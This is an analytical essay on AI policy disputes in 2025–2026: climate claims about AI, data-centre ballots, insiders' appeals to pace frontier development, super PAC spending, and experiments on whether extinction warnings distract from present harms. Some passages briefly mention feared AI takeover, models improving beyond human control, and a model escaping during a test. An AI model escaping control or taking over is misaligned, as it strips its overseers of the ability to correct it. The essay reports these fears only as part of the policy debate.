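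Only 26 per cent of the claims cited a published academic paper, and 36 per cent cited no evidence at all. Most of the others relied on company publications. The IEA's claim that AI can prevent up to half of building material waste, for example, led back to the website of a company that estimates construction costs.

These results are useful, but they are weaker than the word "hoax" in Joshi's title suggests. Several environmental groups commissioned the work. Of his eight sources, four came from Microsoft or its staff and two were chapters of the same IEA report. He counted claims instead of tonnes of emissions saved, so a trivial saving counts as much as a huge one, and he did not examine the models behind the global estimates.

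His categories also favour his conclusion. He classed "narrow" generative AI, including models that propose new chemical structures, as traditional. These models may be small and use little power, but they are the kind of tool that could produce the discovery Schmidt hopes for.

Beyond Fossil Fuels, one of the groups, went further in its press release *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), which called 74 per cent of the claims "unproven". That figure is only the share of claims that cited no published academic paper. Some of those claims could be true, and Joshi accepts that some AI applications have produced measured reductions. He has shown that the evidence for a large net benefit is thin and mostly concerns systems other than chatbots.

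### Efficiency and clean power

Defenders of the industry have two good replies. The first is that AI is becoming far more efficient. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now.

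Schmidt expected high power bills to push companies towards this kind of efficiency, and they probably have. But AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people are using AI, and making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Total demand falls only if efficiency improves faster than use grows, and so far use has grown faster.

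The other reply is that technology companies pay for clean power through long contracts with wind and solar farms. The IEA thinks their spending could also speed up innovation in electricity, including batteries that store power for days. If their money makes such technology cheaper, everyone benefits. Yet Elsayed-Ali notes that Google's emissions had risen by 48 per cent and Microsoft's by 29 per cent. The IEA also expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

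Clean-power investment is a good argument for speeding up permits for data centres that run on clean power. Trump's order and the EPA's guidance relax the rules for data centres that run on gas or coal, and clean-power investment gives no reason to do that.

### Whether climate messages change opinions

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how such promises affect the public. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message, a negative message or nothing. The positive message said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The negative message compared AI's electricity use with that of whole countries. Each message cited either a scientist or a news article, and the choice of source made almost no difference.

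The messages changed people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment much more than their views on regulation. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised expectations by about 21 points and the negative one lowered them by 29. Among people who read no message, support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies averaged 42. The negative message raised support by 5 points. The positive message lowered it by 4, but this effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069), so it is only weak evidence that climate promises reduce support for rules.

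One result fits Joshi's complaint about blurred categories. People became more willing to pay for a chatbot after reading a message about energy-saving software for buildings, which had nothing to do with chatbots. This was one of many secondary results, so it needs repeating. The negative message also had a problem. Its estimate of the electricity needed to add AI to every Google search, 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, is over seven times the IEA's current figure for simple text answers to all internet searches.

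### The November 2026 ballots

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against the data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 measures against data centres that passed, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain large developments. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

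Supporters of data centres promise jobs, investment and property tax revenue. Opponents worry about water, noise and pressure on the grid, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that people almost always brought up their utility bills. These concerns are mostly about immediate, local effects, and a promise to cut global emissions by 2035 does little to address them.

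The 40 results exaggerate how unpopular data centres are, because a town is more likely to hold a vote if many residents are already angry. Gallup's national poll, a better guide, found that roughly 70 per cent of Americans oppose data centres in their area. But people who object to one nearby may not want fewer overall, and a local ban may just move the building and its emissions to a town with weaker rules.

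## The dispute of autumn 2026: insiders ask to slow down, and opponents of regulation call the danger a hoax

Many people who voted against data centres in November 2026 were worried about their utility bills. That summer and autumn, some people who build AI models also asked for limits, because they feared losing control of the technology. President Trump called such fears a hoax. The people predicting catastrophe wanted companies to slow down, and opponents of new rules denied the danger, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of AI narratives would expect.

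### From the July appeal to Anthropic's delay

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a pause itself.

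The appeal and the race argument both rest on the premise that a developer who slows down alone will lose ground. Lehane and Cruz had concluded from this that America should avoid burdening its companies, while the signatories concluded that governments should find a way for every developer to slow down at once. That would require China's agreement and a way to verify compliance, neither of which exists yet.

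On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after about four months. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence.

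Members of Congress were calling for regulation within a day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, who had spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

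Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the weekend after Coxon resigned. He begins with an abundance narrative, predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei still wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, whereas Andreessen treats such cures as the reason not to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably, as Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

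On 19 September Trump wrote that the government would not "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry", and that it could deal with anything bad through the existing justice system. Around the same time he posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Yet within a month a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

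On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company can do little to slow the whole field, which is the problem the July signatories had described.

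### Opponents who reject both stories

Critics of the industry say that visions of the future make ordinary rules look petty. In September, however, legislators wanted more rules because of such a vision, and Trump opposed them by denying that the danger was real. People have denied dangers to fight safety rules since long before AI, and doing so requires no prediction of abundance, tyranny or Chinese victory.

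Free-market writers had already rejected both kinds of narrative. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, which the Cato Institute republished in February, complains that talk of "certain doom" and "endless prosperity" has led legislators to spend their time on edge cases. He thinks typical regulation cannot keep pace with AI, but he also wants measures that a supporter of SB 53 could mostly accept: pilot programmes, rules with expiry dates and compulsory reviews, and agencies that measure whether a rule works.

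City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, is more hostile to regulation. It calls the utopian and apocalyptic claims about AI wild exaggerations, and it opposes licences and limits on computing power. One of its arguments is that AI progress is slowing, as it does in most maturing fields. Progress has since sped up, and in October 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he thought AI might become able to improve itself fully in 2027.

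Its other argument, about costs, has held up better because it does not depend on a forecast. City Journal cites an economist's estimate that complying with existing AI rules costs between $4 billion and $177 billion, and adds that these costs fall hardest on start-ups. The upper figure is 44 times the lower, so the estimate gives little idea of the problem's size, but a legislator could still respond by simplifying the paperwork.

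Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing law, with some modifications, is enough, and says that Trump and Lina Khan agree. But Khan does not claim this in the post he quotes. She warned that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from enforcing current law, but she also wrote, "We can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws."

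Lind argues more convincingly that AI is a tool with many applications, so lawmakers should deal with its uses in medicine, communications or defence separately. Critics who care about hiring software and benefit decisions might well agree. But this approach, like Newsom's preference for rules based on where people use AI, would not cover a model that escapes during a test.

### Who attacked the people giving warnings

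The resignation also set off a wave of attacks on AI safety groups. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, tried to find out who was responsible. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes using keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks.

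He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), and arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation. Versions of these arguments had circulated for a long time, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

Johnston concludes that accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives produced and amplified much of the backlash. He names Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismissed the safety fears as industry hype.

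The analysis shows that well-connected people were among the loudest. It is much weaker evidence of how many sceptics have such connections, because Johnston selected accounts that were promoting the attacks, and his choice of keywords affected which ones he found. If the AI tools missed some kinds of account, his results would omit them too. The sudden increase is weak evidence of coordination, since Coxon's post gave everyone a reason to argue about the same subject on the same day. A similar search of the accounts that praised Coxon would make the test fairer. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI.

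The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, used similar evidence against the other side. It called Coxon's resignation "an op", partly because officers of three AI policy groups shared his post within 15 minutes. The groups or their affiliates had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with anyone. People who work on AI policy would probably share such news quickly anyway, just as investors who oppose regulation would quickly criticise it. Common funding can help explain why a message spreads, but it does not show whether it is true. The Daily Wire itself thinks the government should take the risks seriously.

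Trump's adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had made similar accusations in October 2025. Zeff reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) that the two had separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires.

### Election money on both sides

The two camps also fought through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they stay independent of the candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, but its rivals eventually outspent it. By 6 November 2026, industry-funded groups had spent $27.9 million and groups that wanted stricter rules had spent $44.4 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Another tracker put the total at $79 million.

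| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to the affiliated non-profit), Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
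| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost, counting Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him |

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan explains in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores without gaining an opponent of such laws.

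After that, the industry's main network mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill to require an AI kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports Sledge's finding that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

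Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans that day, so the defeats of the industry's candidates may not mean that voters were punishing them for its support. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. The Democratic wave does not explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in California, but a single race is weak evidence.

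In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *AISN #85* (2026) that more people said the same of corruption or the cost of living. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

### How the industry's critics responded

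Long-time critics of AI companies disagreed about what to make of Coxon. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) thinks the insiders sincerely believe their warnings but are wrong. He describes many of them as ideologues from the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, who have talked one another into extreme conclusions. He expects companies to abandon any promise to slow down once it becomes inconvenient. He doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate them either, so he would rather slow the industry by fighting its data centres.

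Karpf has good reason to doubt voluntary promises, but he is wrong to say that these insiders don't want governments to intervene. The July signatories appealed to the US government, and Coxon proposed a temporary ban. In his September reply to Amodei, Karpf asks the more useful question of who should set the pace. He does not think Anthropic's chief executive should decide, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in his view, was winning the AI race.

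The science writer Philip Ball blames the industry more. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed, and says the companies have achieved "narrative capture" by persuading people that only the companies' own geniuses understand the technology. He objects that journalists repeated the predictions of Coxon, a junior researcher, without examining where they came from.

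That is fair criticism of the coverage. But some of Ball's own examples count against his theory that the AI industry invented the story, though the industry may have spread it. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings years ago, and neither ran an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

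The technology writer Brian Merchant also rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity. Ball wants people to challenge the story, but in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) thinks the fear may strengthen the movement against large technology companies, whose actual conduct he considers bad enough. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) accepts that AI companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate, including marketing, but thinks people should take their warnings seriously anyway. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

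### Testing the theory of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Writers on the left and right suspect that AI companies talk about doom for this purpose. The journalist Karl Bode, for example, wrote in June 2026 that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies will write. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, he expects such rules to permit surveillance and pollution while hindering smaller and foreign competitors.

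If that is right, large AI companies should support frontier AI bills, and the bills should burden small firms more than large ones. Neither was true in California. OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, and asked the state to strengthen SB 53 only after the Hugging Face hack. Its president helped fund the campaign against Bores. Both bills put their main duties on the largest developers, so those duties would not apply to most start-ups. Neither bill permitted more surveillance or pollution.

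Anthropic fits the theory better than OpenAI. It supported SB 53, which has the longer reporting deadlines and narrower whistleblower protections Anthropic had wanted in SB 1047, and it has given millions to a group that campaigns for regulation. A slowdown that bound everyone could also help whichever company was ahead. But the accusers disagree about which company was ahead. Karpf says Anthropic has a motive because it was winning, while The Daily Wire says it has one because OpenAI had just overtaken it. If Anthropic would have a motive either way, its position in the race is not evidence for the theory.

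A milder version of the theory, in which companies accept regulation but shape its details to suit themselves, has more support. Examples include the late changes to SB 53 and Google's proposal for a frontier AI regulator with company representatives on its board and confidential audits. This is ordinary lobbying, and legislators can resist it by reading each clause closely, whatever a company's chief executive believes about human extinction.

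Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress in November. Public First, a group that Anthropic funds, had given $3 million to a super PAC supporting him, and his opponents criticised him for benefiting from it. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports his reply that the group backed him because he got AI rules passed before any other American legislator did. The timing supports him, since he introduced SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic was asking him to weaken it. He now wants a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch, all of which would bind Anthropic. His critics would have a stronger case if he dropped one of these demands after the company objected to it.

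## Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

The insiders' warnings of autumn 2026 led members of Congress to call for more regulation, but the warnings could still do damage if they make people forget about biased hiring software or chatbots that harm children. O'Sullivan and other critics of the industry believe this happens, a view called the distraction hypothesis. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), an academic paper from November, lists strained power grids, water depletion, labour exploitation and surveillance among the conflicts that such talk obscures. That same month, though, worries about power and water helped turn local voters against data centres.

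*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction hypothesis into steps and argues that each needs evidence. For instance, some critics argue that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and it is not obvious why more investment would make anyone care less about bias.

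Hearing about extinction might make people less worried about other harms. It might also change how legislators, funders and editors spend their time and money, even if the public's worries stay the same. Researchers have tested the effect on the public much more thoroughly.

### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from February to June 2024. They randomly assigned 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that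 they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also report p-values corrected for the number of tests. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed ratings compared with the control group, with the corrected p-values in brackets.

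| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most of the ratings for present harms also rose slightly, although only the rise in Study 1 was clearly more than chance. If worry about AI were a fixed quantity, those ratings should have fallen.

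The exception is the 0.42-point drop in the impact of present harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000 and asked each to rate every present harm on the list instead of one picked at random. The p-value in Study 3 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's looks unlikely, but a small one is possible. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title. Hoes is also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

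People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are more concerned about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the Rationalist forum LessWrong, objects that these ratings show only that people consider a catastrophe less likely. The objection is fair, because someone can worry more about the less likely of two dangers. Participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as the impact of bias or lost jobs, which is odd if they took the question literally.

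The experiments measured opinions just after people read five headlines, so they can't show what months of alarming news would do. They also took place two years before the Hugging Face hack, so the warnings may have seemed less realistic than they do now.

The survey also reminded people of present harms by asking about them. Someone preoccupied with extinction might never think about hiring software until a researcher asks about it, and might then sincerely call it a serious problem. An open question, such as what the government should do about AI, would be a better test if it came before any list of harms.

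### Which warnings make people act

A warning can distract people only if it holds their attention, and warnings of extinction seem to do that poorly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

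Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least between messages. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, so people may be put off more by a catastrophe they cannot picture than by catastrophe in general.

This kind of test shows which messages do better than others, but not whether any of them would get someone to attend a town hall. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a reason for political action. The test also can't show whether hearing about extinction weakens a later message about children, as the critics claim it does.

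Most of the researchers work for groups that take extinction seriously and want laws to prevent it. They still advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, because the public support this wins could also help pass laws against larger risks. People who fear extinction are therefore planning to draw more attention to present harms. A critic could fairly ask whether the laws they later propose would address those harms or only extinction.

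Internet searches fit the same pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 open letter and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing doesn't prove that the coverage caused the rise, but news of a present harm seems to have led more people to search for regulation, which two years of warnings about extinction had not done.

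*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, also on LessWrong, describes a similar result from a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests a relative scale, so 14 probably does not mean that 14 per cent of readers would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The Lab, too, wanted to help AI safety campaigners turn concern into action, according to its funding application on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

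Among the present harms, jobs came first in America but did only moderately well in Britain. The environment came first in Britain but was not included in the American test. Extinction came last in both countries.

Australia is a partial exception. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports a survey that asked people to choose their top three AI priorities for the government. They most often chose preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes", which could cover a faulty medical device as well as the end of the world. At least a quarter chose reducing job losses, and at least a quarter chose making companies liable for harm. People may want their government to prevent a catastrophe even if they would not protest about it.

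### Promises of plenty and support for rules

Critics also object to abundance narratives, which could weaken support for regulation without distracting anyone from present harms. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild version of such a narrative on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs. Others read that these technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, read a balanced statement, or read nothing.

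Among participants who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this by 2.6 percentage points, less than half the 6.7 points by which the pessimistic one raised it. The balanced statement raised it by 4 points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups.

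That fading also suggests that showing people headlines once, as the Zurich experiments did, is a poor substitute for years of news. Repeated warnings might have a lasting effect that a single one does not, or people might get used to them.

Battiston and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with surveys about willingness to act. Almost 43 per cent of their participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3 per cent did so when given a link at the end. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention, but no more willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each made them about 3 points less willing to sign.

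In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what kind of AI rules they wanted. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

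People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56 per cent against 44). The gaps on the other two questions were about a quarter as large. People in the United States, where federal policy has emphasised innovation, had one of the strongest preferences for safety. The preference was weakest in India and China, and in China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

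The result was nearly the same whether the rules concerned AI at work, in policing or in war. After more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction, people still wanted safety rules for employers and the police, who use AI in many of the ways that worry the critics. People who thought AI riskier also preferred safety more strongly, which fits the idea that fears about AI add to one another instead of displacing one another. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary what people heard about catastrophe, so they can't say whether support for workplace rules would have been higher without the warnings. They also didn't tell people what they would have to give up for safety, and someone who prefers safety in the abstract might choose differently if the rule delayed a cancer drug by a year.

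### Legislators, funders and journalists

None of these studies observed legislators at work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the Zurich results count against a simple effect on individuals. It leaves open whether catastrophe narratives influence funding, expertise and the attention of regulators, and there is little evidence on those effects.

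The best numbers are about news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts a worldwide sample of articles on AI risk by subject. About half (50.6 per cent) dealt with risks to society, 7.24 per cent with existential risks and 1.86 per cent with environmental risks. In the United States, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that about a fifth of the articles in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets dealt with misinformation. Existential risks did not dominate the news, although they received nearly four times as much coverage worldwide as environmental risks. These shares can't show what editors would have printed in place of stories about existential risks, and both counts predate autumn 2026.

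In Congress, stories about the future do seem to have distracted from present harms, but they were mostly stories of abundance. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines a series of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in which ten of the sixteen participants represented industry. They spoke of curing cancer and addressing climate change, and the senators largely accepted that such benefits were coming. According to the analysis, this made the benefits seem more important than any present harm, such as automated scams against older people. The analysis relies on representative passages, so it can't show how much time senators would otherwise have spent on scams.

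A more systematic approach is to count mentions of each AI risk, as *Regulating AI* (2026) does to compare state committee reports with academic research. But the paper gives every mention the same weight, whether it is a passing remark about bias or a long discussion of it.

Warnings of catastrophe are more likely to distract people from present harms through funding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This helped people who shared the concern find jobs in AI labs, think tanks and the federal government, where they could influence which problems officials work on. But donors who give because they fear extinction might not otherwise have funded work on present harms, such as a campaign against facial recognition.

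Some groups that work on present harms raised more money after the warnings of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These funders might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

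The record on legislation is mixed. California passed laws on present harms in the same session as SB 1047. The EU postponed its rules on hiring software but not its rules on the largest models, though apparently for reasons other than fear of extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, has given up both forms of the hypothesis. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him admitting he was "wrong about the distraction argument", and he says he changed his mind more than a year before the Zurich paper appeared. He thinks that since Biden's 2023 order, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

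The experiments support his view of individuals, because they refute the claim that a few headlines about catastrophe make people much less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. He may well be right about institutions too, but examples of two causes advancing together can't show how much progress either would have made alone. The hypothesis that warnings of catastrophe distract institutions remains untested.

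The events of September 2026 would make a reasonable test, because Coxon's resignation was sudden and unrelated to any bill on hiring software or deepfakes. A researcher could compare how much time congressional committees spent on such harms in the weeks before and after it, and check whether bills about them stalled more often than bills unrelated to AI. The comparison with other bills is necessary because an election was approaching, which tends to slow all of Congress's work.

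## Proposals to enforce law against harms already documented

Critics who prioritise harms from AI in use today, such as hiring software and workplace surveillance, want governments to enforce existing laws first, and then to add duties for the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Two documents from 2025 set out this programme: a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, and a roadmap from AI Now Institute.

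### AlgorithmWatch's objections to long-term reasoning

AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, including those from very powerful AI. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to the way many people reason about these risks.

Loi and colleagues object to the assumption that AGI is inevitable, which they say treats a guess about the future as a fixed condition that every other policy has to accommodate. They see AGI as one possible result of policy, which governments could promote or avoid. This is a fair criticism of Sam Altman, whom they quote as confident that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, but it does not apply to MIRI, which asks governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

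They also object to false precision. Longtermists often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million counts as saving a million lives, so it takes priority over a hospital that saves 10,000. But the one-in-a-million figure is somebody's judgement about an unprecedented event, and nobody has measured it the way they could measure how often a coin lands heads.

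Loi and colleagues suspect that such calculations also favour dangers with short, simple causes. Human rights violations might weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a grave threat, but that chain of events is hard to model, so it gets less attention. They accept that confirming this bias would take empirical research.

The objection is strong against calculations that depend on trillions of future people, but weaker against Bostrom's approach, which counts only people alive now. An unreliable probability estimate does not justify treating the risk as zero, and nobody has measured the probability that rights violations will lead to collapse either.

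Loi and colleagues also object that a policy built on survival is less neutral than it looks. It seems impartial because everyone wants humanity to survive, but it is easier to put a number on extinction than on dignity or justice, so those values tend to drop out of the calculation. They think benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

Critics add that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to worry about, because either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. This argument overlooks the cost of complying with laws written to prevent catastrophe, which can be high enough that companies oppose them, as OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

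AlgorithmWatch sets its own priorities by asking whose rights a system affects, who has power over it, and whether the people affected had a say. It develops tools for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights and investigates how AI works in particular places. In one project, it studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that their safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. This approach is good at finding problems that a global risk estimate would miss. The position paper offers much less guidance on how a regulator should choose between two serious problems when it can pursue only one.

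### AI Now's roadmap

AI Now Institute calls its agenda "zero-trust", meaning that companies should have to prove their systems work and do no harm. Its roadmap covers much more than AI law:

| Instrument | What AI Now proposes |
|---|---|
| Existing law | Enforce it vigorously, and give agencies enough money and technical staff to investigate AI |
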